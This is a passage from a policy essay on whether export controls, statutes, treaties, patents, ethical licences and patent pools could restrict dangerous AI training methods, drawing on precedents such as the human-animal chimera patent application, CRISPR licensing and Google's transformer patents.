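The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Since China produces most of the leading open-weight models, this exemption could matter more than the controls. The exemption also gives the draft the same weakness as the American rules, because neither government would use its export controls to keep a published method secret.

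### Restricting research by statute or treaty

Congress could pass a law that directly restricts dangerous AI research. Mark and Scher suggest modeling it on the Atomic Energy Act, so that agencies could classify sensitive AI research even when private companies or universities did it. If Congress also copied the born secret rule, the Californian method would be secret from the moment someone discovered it. The law would also bind a second American laboratory that found the method independently, and academics whom the export rules leave free to publish.

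The government would need a new statute, because no agency now has the power to classify private AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to authorise such a significant power clearly. An agency would then have to write rules, and Mark and Scher show that this could be slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take 90 more. Even without drafting time, these steps could take seven or eight months, about as long as rivals usually need to catch up. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process.

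A new statute would not remove the free speech problem. A classification label does not by itself stop a journal from printing a paper, so the government might have to ask a court for an injunction and meet the Pentagon Papers test. Detecting violations would also be extremely difficult, as Mark and Scher acknowledge, because AI research needs far less specialised material than nuclear weapons do.

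Congress might have more success with a licensing system for models, which would be a use control. Developers would need approval before training or releasing a powerful model, whatever method they used. The system would cover a rival that rediscovered the Californian method, and it could apply even after the method became public. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept it if it had clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and if the government had to justify each refusal. The Trump administration has already moved in this direction, with what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear which models it covered.

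No American statute can stop a foreign laboratory from doing the research. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The treaty would cover a method that nobody had patented, published or exported, including one discovered in a government laboratory. The ban on research would be much harder to verify than the limits on training, which inspectors could check by tracking chips, because a dangerous research idea may exist only in a notebook or a conversation.

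## Owning a patent in order to forbid a technique

Anyone with a new invention can apply for a patent, whereas only governments can pass a statute or sign a treaty against dangerous AI research. Suppose the Californian laboratory patents its method for training models to design pathogens, then refuses to license it. American patent law would in principle forbid everyone else in the country to use the method, even a competitor that found it independently. An activist group could do the same with a method it invented, and two opponents of biotechnology tried something similar in 1997.

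### The human-animal chimera application

That December, Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, and the activist Jeremy Rifkin applied for a US patent on chimeras, creatures that contain cells from more than one species. BioCentury's *Lehman irked by patent ploy* (1998) reports that they claimed both embryos made from human and non-human cells and a method of making them. Newman did not intend to make any. The Independent reported that the applicants wanted to prevent anyone from breeding the creatures, and a patent would have helped them do that. But Newman also stood to gain from a refusal. BioSpace's *U.S. Denies Patent For A Too-Human Hybrid* describes his goal as a legal precedent that would keep others from profiting from similar inventions.

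On 1 April 1998 Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents, announced that his office would never approve the application or any other "immoral inventions". Legal scholars were shocked, as Dowie recounts in *Gods and Monsters* (2004), because the law required the office to stay silent until it had decided. The Washington Post (1998) reported the next day that the office refused patents on human beings because of the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The office had never had to decide how human an animal must be to deserve the same protection.

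The patent office rejected the application in June 1999, partly because the claims were broad enough to include a human being, according to BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999). Newman and Rifkin persisted. Kamenetsky's *Chimera conflict* reports that when scientists discussed making human-mouse embryos for research, Rifkin warned that they would be liable for infringement if the patent was granted. He could not yet have stopped them, because a pending application gives no right to forbid anything.

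The final rejection came on 11 February 2005. Animal People's *Patent on hybrid human denied* (2005) quotes a senior patent official who doubted that anyone could separate humans from nonhumans "in terms of crude percentages".

The decision gave Newman his precedent, but PBS's *Extended Interview Stuart Newman* notes that it did not rule out patents on other kinds of chimeras. It also left researchers free to make chimeras, because nobody owned the technique. Even if the patent had been granted, it would have expired in December 2017. In 2021 an international team reported that it had grown embryos with human and monkey cells at a laboratory in China, where an American patent would not have applied.

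The refusal may have discouraged some biotechnology companies, which often rely on patents to recover the cost of their research. It would matter much less to an AI company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets. Anyone who wants to block an AI method this way therefore has to obtain the patent and then enforce it.

### Which AI methods US law will patent

Training an AI model consists largely of calculation, and American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical ones. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) describes the two-step test that courts have applied since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). A court first asks whether the patent's claims, the sentences that define what the owner can forbid, are directed to an abstract idea or something else that the law excludes. If they are, the court asks whether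 the claims add an inventive concept that turns the idea into a patentable invention.

| Decision | What the claims covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Recentive v. Fox*, appeals court, April 2025 | Ordinary machine learning applied to event schedules and broadcast maps | Not eligible |
| *Ex parte Desjardins*, patent office, September 2025 | A way to train a model on new tasks while protecting what it learned before | Eligible, but obvious |
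| A case against Amazon, appeals court, February 2026 | A type of machine learning | Not eligible |
| *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, appeals court, July 2026 | A trained neural network that assesses photographs of teeth | Not eligible |

Under *Recentive*, applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not enough to make them patentable. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025). Mealey's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026) reports that the appeals court ruled for Amazon in a separate dispute in February 2026.

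This rule is a serious problem for the blocking plan. A developer might produce a dangerous capability by training a standard model on unusual data, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus. Only the data would be new, so probably nobody could patent the method.

In *Dental Monitoring*, one of the patents required training on more than 1,000 labelled images of teeth, but the judges treated training on specialised data as a normal part of machine learning. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the decision does not bind later panels of the court and does not make every machine learning patent ineligible.

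A new training method has a better chance of being patented. The inventors in *Desjardins* addressed "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. A patent office panel agreed that their claims included mathematics, but found that the invention also improved how the model itself worked and reduced the storage it needed. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), a memorandum from a deputy commissioner, added the decision to the manual that examiners follow.

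Examiners must follow that manual, but courts need not, so a court could still find a patent invalid when its owner sues. Kim also told examiners to consider whether a claim covers a particular solution or only the idea of an outcome. The Californian laboratory might therefore patent its own training method, but it is unlikely to get a patent on every way of training a model to design pathogens.

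Stressing the danger could also backfire in Europe. The European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to public order or morality. A refusal on that ground would leave anyone free to use the method.

### Inventing the method first

Since nobody can patent a technique that researchers have already published, a group that wanted to use patents to block dangerous methods would have to discover them first. The group would then be doing the research it hopes to prevent, and its own staff could leak the results.

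A new method can still be too obvious to patent. The panel in *Desjardins* rejected the claims for that reason, according to IP Update's *Ex parte Desjardins*. An applicant has to distinguish the method from a very large body of earlier work. *Inventing AI* (2026), a study by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, counted 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025, of which about 23 per cent concerned generative AI and 9 per cent concerned AI agents. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports that patent offices granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83 per cent more than three years earlier. American grants have fallen by about 7 per cent since 2023.

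Even a valid patent may not stop a company that was already using the method in secret. US patent law gives a defence to a company that had used a process commercially in the United States for at least a year before the patent owner applied for the patent or disclosed the invention. Some leading AI companies might be able to use this defence.

Ownership can also remain uncertain for years. The Broad Institute, a research centre connected with MIT and Harvard, and the University of California have both claimed foundational patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Their American dispute began in 2016 and reached a second appeal, which *A Bare Hope of a Result* (Sherkow, 2025) discusses. If two laboratories claimed the same AI method and only one wanted to block it, the other might license it freely during the dispute.

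### Teaching people outside the patent's reach

A patent would publish the Californian laboratory's method to the whole world but bind only people in the countries that granted it. A foreign government or a criminal group would get instructions that it might otherwise have spent months working out. A secrecy order would prevent publication, but it would also hold back the patent.

Patenting makes more sense when a method is about to become public anyway. If three competitors are likely to publish within the year, the laboratory loses little by disclosing the method and gains some power over companies in the countries where it files. But if the laboratory overestimates how quickly others will rediscover the method, it discloses a secret that might have lasted for years.

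Filing abroad also means persuading each country's patent office and courts. China matters most after the United States, and its inventors already file heavily. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) counts more than 43,000 Chinese patent families (groups of applications for the same invention, sometimes in several countries) published in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous decade. Foley & Lardner also caution that many applications will not become enforceable patents.

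A company can sometimes avoid a patent by moving part of its work abroad. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), a US appeals court held that a company uses a patented process within the United States only if it performs every step there. An AI developer could therefore perform one step of a patented training method in a country without a matching patent and the rest in the United States. US patent law's rule on imported products might still apply, but only if a court accepted that model weights are a product.

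### Finding the infringer and getting an injunction

If a competitor trains a model with the Californian method inside its own data centre, the laboratory needs some evidence before it can sue. It might find a clue in a technical paper, hear from a former employee or notice something unusual in the model's answers. An open-weight model's files reveal its architecture, so a patent on an architecture should be easier to enforce than one on a training procedure.

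Once a patent owner sues, the court can order the competitor to hand over training records. But a judge may dismiss a complaint based only on suspicion, and the owner cannot search every data centre to find out whom to accuse. Dental Monitoring knew which product to challenge because Align offered its photograph-checking service to orthodontists, but an AI developer that trains a model for its own use has no product for an outsider to examine.

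Winning the case may not stop the use. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner has no automatic right to an injunction. The owner must show that:

1. it has suffered an injury that cannot be undone;
2. money would not make up for the injury;
3. an injunction is fair, given the hardship to each side;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The court refused to rule out injunctions for owners who do not use their own inventions, citing university researchers who would rather license a patent than build a business. But since then, owners without a competing product have often received money instead of an injunction.

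A laboratory that refuses all licences can argue that no payment would compensate it, because its whole purpose is to keep the method out of use. But the first part of the test concerns injury to the patent owner, and a laboratory with no product loses no sales. The danger to everyone else would matter mainly under the public interest part of the test. The competitor could reply that the same model speeds up vaccine research and that Congress, not a patent owner, should decide which research is too dangerous.

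If the judge refused an injunction and set a royalty instead, the competitor could legally keep using the technique by paying the royalty. This might deter a small company, but a large one could treat it as another cost of training.

Getting and enforcing a patent is also slow compared with AI research. An application filed in December 2026 might become a patent in early 2029, and a lawsuit could easily last until 2031. The applicant can pay for faster examination, which aims for a final decision in about a year, but the lawsuit could still take years, and rivals usually match a leading model within months.

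### Governments that can override the owner

A patent owner cannot get an injunction against the US government, because 28 U.S.C. § 1498 limits the owner to compensation. The statute also protects contractors who use the invention for the government with its authorisation. An AI company with a defence contract could therefore use a blocked method for that work, but not for its ordinary customers.

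The government has used this power to save money in ordinary times as well as in emergencies. In the late 1950s, a military agency used it to buy the antibiotic tetracycline more cheaply, according to *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021). After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the threat of government use helped lower the price of ciprofloxacin, another antibiotic.

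Public funding gives the government further rights. A university that patents an invention made with federal money must usually give the government a free licence. The funding agency can also "march in" and make the university license others, for example if the university has not taken steps to put the invention to practical use. A university that patented a dangerous method to stop anyone from using it would give the agency that reason to step in. As of 2021 no agency had formally used this power, so it poses a small risk to the plan.

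Other countries can issue compulsory licences, which let a company use a patent without its owner's consent. International trade rules allow them and relax the usual requirements in a national emergency. Brazil, India and Thailand are among the countries that have used them, mainly to make medicines cheaper. Such licences are very rare in the United States.

An owner who never uses a patent is especially exposed to compulsory licensing. Under the Paris Convention, an international patent treaty, a country may license an invention to others if the owner has failed to use it for three years after the grant or four years after filing, whichever is later. The owner can justify this with "legitimate reasons", and public safety might qualify, but the country that wants the method would decide whether it does.

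### Designing around the patent

A competitor infringes only if it uses every element of a patent claim or a close equivalent, so it can look for a different method with the same result. Suppose someone patents a way to prevent catastrophic forgetting that measures how important each of a model's parameters is to its old tasks, then keeps the important ones nearly unchanged. Another developer could instead mix old training examples with the new ones, which would preserve many of the model's old skills without measuring the parameters.

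The owner can write broader claims, but these are more likely to overlap with earlier work or be rejected as abstract ideas. Patenting several related methods would help, but it would disclose those methods to the public too.

CRISPR shows how quickly a field can move beyond its first patents. The early patent disputes concerned an enzyme called Cas9, but scientists soon developed other enzymes and more precise ways to edit genes. Scheinerman and Sherkow cite an analysis in which technical improvements accounted for 45 per cent of CRISPR patents worldwide. AI agents could speed up the search for alternatives to a patented technique.

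Expiry is a smaller problem, since most of today's training methods will probably be obsolete long before their patents run out. If a method were still dangerous when its patent expired, anyone could follow the published instructions without permission.

### Licences for gene editing

If a patent owner offers conditional licences instead of refusing everyone, users have less reason to design around the patent, and those who apply for a licence identify themselves to the owner. The Broad Institute has used conditional licences for its CRISPR patents since 2014, when it made an agreement with Editas Medicine, which develops treatments for human diseases. In 2016 it licensed the technology to Monsanto, an agricultural company.

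| Licensee | Excluded use | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Editas, 2014 | Changing human germ cells or embryos | Future generations could inherit the changes |
| Editas, 2014 | Changing animal cells to make organs for human transplants | None given in the published summaries |
| Monsanto, 2016 | Gene drives, which spread a gene quickly through a wild population | They could disrupt ecosystems |
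| Monsanto, 2016 | Making sterile seeds | Farmers would have to buy seeds every year; plants that are naturally sterile are exempt |
| Monsanto, 2016 | Changing tobacco for commercial tobacco products | Smoking harms health; basic research and the manufacture of other products are exempt |

These terms come from *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) and *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, by the institute's chief business officer, Rozen. The institute kept its agricultural exclusions when it later offered joint licences with the seed company Pioneer, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*. Without that agreement, a company might have sought rights from Pioneer on looser terms.

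It is hard to tell how much difference the exclusions made, because Monsanto may have given up uses it had no plans for. Rozen acknowledged that nobody had ever sold sterile seeds, although the idea was more than 30 years old, and that several federal agencies already regulated many of these risks.

The licences also have a gap for academic research, where scientists often try a risky technique before any company wants to sell it. The Broad Institute says in *Licensing gene editing systems* that it has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences, but that academics and nonprofit organisations do not need a written one.

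In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited with CRISPR when they were embryos. The institute's refusal to license this use did not stop him. A Chinese court sent him to prison under criminal law, but only after the children were born.

### Esvelt's plan for gene drives

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wanted to use patents to control academic research as well. He had worked out in 2014 how to build a gene drive with CRISPR and was a co-inventor on Harvard's patent application. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but an escaped lab animal could spread an experimental drive in the wild.

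Esvelt had seen that an inventor has little control over an idea. Within months of his work, a California laboratory independently thought of the same technique and used it on fruit flies. MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) reports that the laboratory's safety controls were imperfect. Esvelt imagined one of the flies escaping and a wave of yellow flies spreading across the country.

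Esvelt proposed to let scientists use the patented technology only if they disclosed their plans before starting an experiment and followed agreed safety procedures. He compared this with "copyleft", in which programmers use copyright to keep software open. American patent owners traditionally don't sue academic researchers, though the law generally allows it. Jacob Sherkow, a law professor, told the magazine that the plan could work, though Esvelt might have to take some scientists to court.

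The proposal used a patent to make research more open, which a secrecy order cannot do. An AI laboratory could do the same by patenting a risky training method and licensing it only to developers who announced large training runs and let outsiders test the resulting models. This would help only if the patent was hard to work around and the laboratory could detect infringement.

By 2020 Esvelt had turned to another aim, preventing commercial use. His presentation to the European Parliament, *Briefing on Gene Drive Technology* (Esvelt, 2020), described the technology as "100% non-profit" because intellectual property blocked such use. Target Malaria, which develops gene drives, describes a similar approach in *Intellectual property*. It sees free licences as a way to track who uses its tools and send them updates. Neither document shows that a patent has stopped a dangerous experiment, and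 companies may have had little interest in gene drives anyway.

### Whether patent owners should make the rules

Guerrini and colleagues argue that conditional licences can serve as interim rules while governments decide what to do. A single patent owner can act without waiting for a national consensus, and an inventor may foresee misuse before anyone else does. Unlike most professional guidelines, a licence is enforceable in court and can include penalties. It can also be narrower than a statute, as the exception for tobacco research shows. Society then has years, until the patent expires, to make public rules.

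Guerrini and colleagues accept that a restricted licence is worth less, so an owner with large financial interests may not want to include restrictions. Owners may also disagree about what is harmful. If one forbids a use and another sells licences for it, the careful owner loses income and the public gets little protection. They therefore recommend using licences alongside public regulation, and ask owners to publish their restrictions and reasons.

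A deeper objection is that the patent owner is unelected, and a private company could use the same power to protect its profits while claiming to act ethically. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer to keep competitors from offering other tests. The Supreme Court rejected patents on natural human genes in 2013, but Myriad still had a database of genetic variants that its new competitors lacked. An AI company that controlled a safety-related patent might likewise gain an advantage that outlasted the patent.

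Sherkow, who co-wrote the 2017 article in favour of ethical licences, was more cautious in 2021, when he and Scheinerman warned that owners could quickly reverse their restrictions. They suggested giving the public a say, for example through panels of randomly chosen citizens. Public input would make the rules more legitimate but slower to set, and speed is one of the main arguments for leaving the rules to owners.

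The objection about democracy is weaker when the danger is clear and governments have already condemned it. Few people would want a vote on whether a company may forbid its customers to make biological weapons. The objection is much stronger when a patent owner wants to forbid a whole training method that other people use for medicine.

### Responsible AI licences

AI developers have tried conditional licences too, but most of these rely on copyright and contract, not patents. A responsible AI licence lets people use a model, program or dataset while forbidding listed harmful uses, and usually requires anyone who passes it on to keep the same restrictions. The developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion released their models under such licences in 2022.

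*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 40,000 software and model repositories had these licences by the end of 2023. That figure measures how many developers chose the terms and is little evidence of whether users obeyed them.

Licence restrictions often disappear as models move from one developer to another. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of models on a popular sharing site with those of the applications built from them. In 35.5 per cent of the moves from model to application, developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Later users may therefore never see the rules they are supposed to follow. The study covers restrictive terms in general, not only bans on harmful uses, and a missing clause does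 not prove that anyone caused harm.

Some major developers have also stopped using such restrictions. DeepSeek attached a list of forbidden uses to the weights of V3 in December 2024, but released R1 the next month under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that permits any use.

A responsible AI licence is easier to obtain than a patent, because the developer only has to write and attach the terms. It can apply from the day a model is released and does not require the developer to disclose the training method. But it has much less reach. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright probably does not cover model weights, the licence may not bind someone who receives a copied file without agreeing to anything. It also does not bind a competitor who learns the method and trains a new model, whom a patent would cover.

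Both kinds of licence depend on someone noticing a violation. A developer who hosts a model can check customers' requests and close an account. Once people can download the weights and run them on their own computers, the developer may learn about misuse only after the harm has happened. Suing a terrorist group for breach of licence would achieve nothing.

### Why gene editing was easier to govern

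The Broad Institute had influence because a few institutions controlled the patents that most commercial users of CRISPR needed. *Beyond the Edit*, a review of gene editing in cereals, still describes the foundational CRISPR-Cas9 patents as belonging mainly to a few institutions. The common exclusions that the institute and Pioneer agreed on covered a large share of the agricultural market.

No comparable group controls AI. Samsung filed the most AI patent applications in 2025, but its 2,162 were only about 1 per cent of the world total in the IFI CLAIMS study. Huawei and Google came next, and the top three together filed less than 3 per cent. Some of the companies with the most advanced models filed very few. OpenAI filed 35 applications worldwide and Anthropic 8, while IFI CLAIMS found no patents at DeepSeek or xAI. A few of these patents could still prove important, but nobody has to ask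 one or two owners for permission before training a model.

Commercial users of gene editing are also more visible. A seed company eventually sells seeds and a drug company needs approval before it can sell a treatment, so regulators and competitors have a chance to examine the products. A gene drive normally carries its editing machinery in the animal's DNA, where scientists can find it by sequencing, but a model's weights contain no similar record of the training method.

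Gene editing companies also spend years on field trials or clinical tests, long enough for a patent owner to negotiate a licence or go to court. An AI developer can put a new method into a product within months, and may have replaced the method by the time the patent office grants the patent.

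## Defensive patents and defensive publication

Unlike Newman and Esvelt, who wanted patents to restrict other people's work, large technology companies more often want them to keep others from restricting their own. In *Protecting Open Innovation*, Schultz and Urban (2012) define defensive patenting as seeking patents to deter lawsuits rather than to earn licence fees or exclude competitors.

Defensive patents deter lawsuits by letting their owner sue back. When two companies each own patents that the other's products infringe, a lawsuit by one can lead to a countersuit by the other. Both then have to pay lawyers to argue over dozens or even hundreds of claims, and either might have to stop selling a product. So neither sues, and they may sign a cross-licence that lets each use the other's patents. Schultz and Urban suggest that filing 3,000 patents a year is worthwhile for a company like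 Microsoft because each one gives it another possible countersuit.

The threat of a countersuit fails against a patent owner with no products, because there is nothing to countersue over. Several recent lawsuits may come from such owners. MIT has filed three patent suits against cloud companies since May 2026, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon (Robert 2026, *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*). In September a company called Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five AI patents (Quinn 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). In November a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the central mechanism of most language models (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). Such suits could make AI development more expensive, but they target companies with money, whether or not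 those companies are doing anything dangerous.

### Google's transformer patents

Google filed its earliest patent application on the transformer design on 23 May 2017, according to the European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023). Its researchers published the design the following month in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Because Google filed before publishing, it kept its patent rights in countries that allow no grace period after publication. It received its first US patent on the design on 22 October 2019, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, and another in July 2020, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020).

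The original transformer has two parts, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. In the forum discussion *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly?*, a commenter argues that Google's patent covers only designs with both parts, whereas OpenAI's GPT-2 uses just a decoder. But Google also applied for a patent on decoder-only transformers, described in *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). The gap in Google's patent coverage may therefore be smaller than the commenter thought.

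Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents, although its competitors have built their businesses on transformers. Fear of countersuits can explain only part of this restraint. OpenAI had 11 US patents in October 2024, according to *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) by the patent law firm MBHB. OpenAI could hardly have countersued on its own, though its partner Microsoft had received more than 1,800 patents in 2023 alone. Google may also have worried that a court would find its claims too abstract, or that a lawsuit would deter researchers it wanted to hire.

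Google's transformer patents have not kept the architecture from spreading across the industry. They should last until about 2038, so Google or a later owner could still enforce them.

### What AI companies promise

OpenAI published a pledge about its patents on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). In the version in *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents "only" defensively. The promise does not protect anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

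MBHB argues that the last exception is broad enough to cover a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers, or even a critic. It adds that a website statement is not a contract, that OpenAI can withdraw the pledge at any time, and that the pledge probably would not bind a company that bought the patents. Law professor Shubha Ghosh also found it unclear whether the pledge had any legal backing, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*.

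MBHB may go too far in treating the pledge as no defence. Schultz and Urban explain that a company sued despite a pledge can plead estoppel, a rule against going back on a promise that someone else has reasonably relied on. The company would have to prove that it knew of the promise and acted on it. Courts have little experience with such arguments. The UK High Court was the first court to analyse a patent pledge, in a dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, according to *OpenAI’s patent pledge*, which applies the decision to OpenAI.

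By August 2024, before the pledge, OpenAI had nine patents. It had paid for fast examination and obtained some of them within nine or ten months, which suggested that it might want to use them. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) suggested that OpenAI intended to enforce the patents or bargain with them. The pledge to use them defensively does not contradict this, because defensive use is also a form of bargaining.

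Anthropic owns about 17 patent families and bought nearly all of them, according to PatentVest, a company that sells patent analysis. The one it filed itself covers an agent that operates a computer. PatentVest concludes that both companies patent their products but not the underlying science. If so, even a binding promise about their patents would have little to do with dangerous training methods.

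### The Open Invention Network and the Defensive Patent License

Some companies make firmer promises through a patent pool, in which many owners license their patents together. The Open Invention Network began in 2005 to protect Linux, a free operating system, and now covers other open-source software too. In January 2026 it launched a new version of its agreement, with commitments from more than 100 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Ant Group (Open Invention Network, 2026). The network's *Facts at a Glance* lists more than 4,100 members in the whole pool, with over three million patents and applications. More than 300 of these members have joined the new version, which costs large companies $24,000 a year and is free for the smallest.

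Under the Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, each member lets the others use its patents free of charge in more than 5,700 software packages named in published lists. The license covers a patented training method only where one of those packages carries it out.

Schultz and Urban's Defensive Patent License is broader. Each member licenses all its current and future patents to every other member and promises not to start a patent suit against them, but may still sue outsiders. An announcement from the Defensive Patent License publicised a commitment by the internet activist John Gilmore and invited people without patents to join on the same terms.

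| | OpenAI's pledge | Open Invention Network | Defensive Patent License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone outside the exceptions | Members | Members |
| Patents covered | All of OpenAI's | Members' patents, but only for use in listed software | All of the members' patents |
| What ends a user's protection | Threatening, suing or harming OpenAI or its users | Suing another member over listed software | Suing another member, or leaving |
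| How the owner gets out | By changing or withdrawing the statement | With 30 days' notice | With six months' notice |
| After a sale of the patents | Probably does not bind the buyer | Binds the buyer | Binds the buyer |

Neither agreement lets a member withdraw all its licences by leaving. A company that limits its commitment to the Open Invention Network must continue to license existing members, including under patents it acquires in the following year. A company that leaves the Defensive Patent License cannot cancel the licences it has already granted, but the remaining members can cancel the licences they granted to it.

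These terms address a weakness of informal promises. When the web services company Commerce One went bankrupt in 2004, it auctioned 39 patents on basic web technology. Other companies feared that the patents would go to an aggressive owner, until a subsidiary of the software company Novell bought them for $15.5 million.

### Defensive publication

An inventor who only wants to keep others from patenting a method can publish it, which makes it prior art against later patents on the method or obvious improvements to it. For example, *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention* (Ding and Soricut, 2019) describes a transformer in which each position in a text draws only on positions within a fixed distance. Ding and Soricut posted it on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website for defensive publications, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text.

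Defensive publication costs much less than a patent, but it works only if a patent examiner or a court finds the document. Schultz and Urban report that American examiners spend 8 to 18 hours on each application. The document can be hard to find because engineers often publish code without a plain explanation, and patent lawyers may describe the same invention in unfamiliar words, as in one patent that called a children's slide "an elongated trough".

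Publishing a method makes it permanently available to everyone. For a dangerous method, publication gives up both disclosure control and use control. Publication would make more sense for a safety technique, such as a way to detect when a model is helping someone build a weapon, because no company could then patent the technique and charge its competitors for using it.

### Whether defensive patents restrain anyone

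Defensive patenting normally keeps techniques in use. A company with a large defensive portfolio could in theory use it to forbid a dangerous technique, but the promises that lead others to trust that its patents are defensive would make this harder.

Suppose the Californian laboratory patents its pathogen-design method, then joins the Defensive Patent License. It would have to license that patent to every other member, so any competitor could get the method by joining. If the laboratory instead relies on the mutual threat of patent lawsuits, it remains free to sue. But a competitor with its own patents could countersue over the laboratory's ordinary products, so the laboratory would risk its business to stop a single use of the method.

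OpenAI's pledge leaves it slightly more room to act against dangerous uses, because it lets OpenAI sue someone whose activities harm its users. However, this exception protects OpenAI and its customers, while a pathogen would threaten everyone. The pledge also does not commit OpenAI to sue over dangerous uses.

### A pool that rewards restraint

A patent pool could instead be designed to discourage the use of dangerous AI methods. It would collect patents on useful methods and license them only to members who agreed not to use any on a list of dangerous ones. A developer that refused would have to do without the useful methods or risk a lawsuit.

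Under this plan, nobody would have to invent a dangerous technique or describe it in a patent in order to forbid it, because the pool's power would come from ordinary methods that are already public. Members could also agree to inspections of their training records, which would make violations easier to detect than patent infringement usually is. To keep members from leaving once they had what they wanted, the pool could copy the exit terms of the Defensive Patent License.

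The list would have to describe each dangerous method precisely enough for inspectors to recognise it, but if it were published, anyone could learn from it which methods to try. A secret list would be safer, but outsiders could not check whether the members were using it to limit competition.

The patent pool's power would depend on essential patents, meaning those a developer cannot avoid infringing if it wants to build a competitive model. A single valid essential patent could exclude a developer. No fixed percentage of all AI patents would be enough, because a developer could avoid infringing even a thousand patents if the methods they covered had good substitutes.

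The pool would therefore have to cover every practical way of doing at least one necessary step. If a step can be done in three ways, and the pool has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding a valid patent on each, it has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of covering all three.

The pool would also need nearly all the essential patents held by AI companies that might refuse its terms. If it has nine out of ten and a company outside the pool owns the last, that company can threaten the pool's members just as they can threaten it, and the likely result is a cross-licence with no safety conditions.

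Nobody has shown which AI patents are essential, if any are. Google's transformer patents are the most obvious candidates, but Google would have to contribute them and end years of apparent restraint in enforcing them. Companies that built on the transformer during those years might argue that Google had led them to expect no lawsuit. Ownership of AI patents is so scattered that the pool would probably need many members before they could be confident it held enough patents.

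A developer with no patents can still be sued for infringing the pool's patents. But it has less reason to join or stay, because it has no portfolio to protect and leaves no licences behind if it goes. If it also keeps its training methods secret, the pool may never have enough evidence to sue. DeepSeek and xAI show that a company can build strong models without any known patents.

A laboratory in China could ignore the pool's American patents while it trained a model, then publish the weights. The pool might still sue an American company that ran the model, if the model's design infringed a US patent, but suing everyone who ran it on their own computer would be impractical. Alibaba joined the new Open Invention Network agreement, which shows that Chinese companies will enter a patent pool when it benefits them, but that pool does not require them to give up any capability.

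American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to use certain technologies could qualify. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as a way to prevent unsafe work. It held that they could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A safety pool would have a better case if it left prices alone and restricted competition only over a short list of methods, but a safety motive would not be enough to make it legal.

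Regulators also have a reason to distrust patent agreements that slow a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly through an agreement to share their patents. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

A current lawsuit may give a clearer answer for AI. Its plaintiffs argue that leading AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate efforts to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The claim concerns an alleged agreement, not a patent pool, but a ruling against the companies would make a safety pool much riskier to join.

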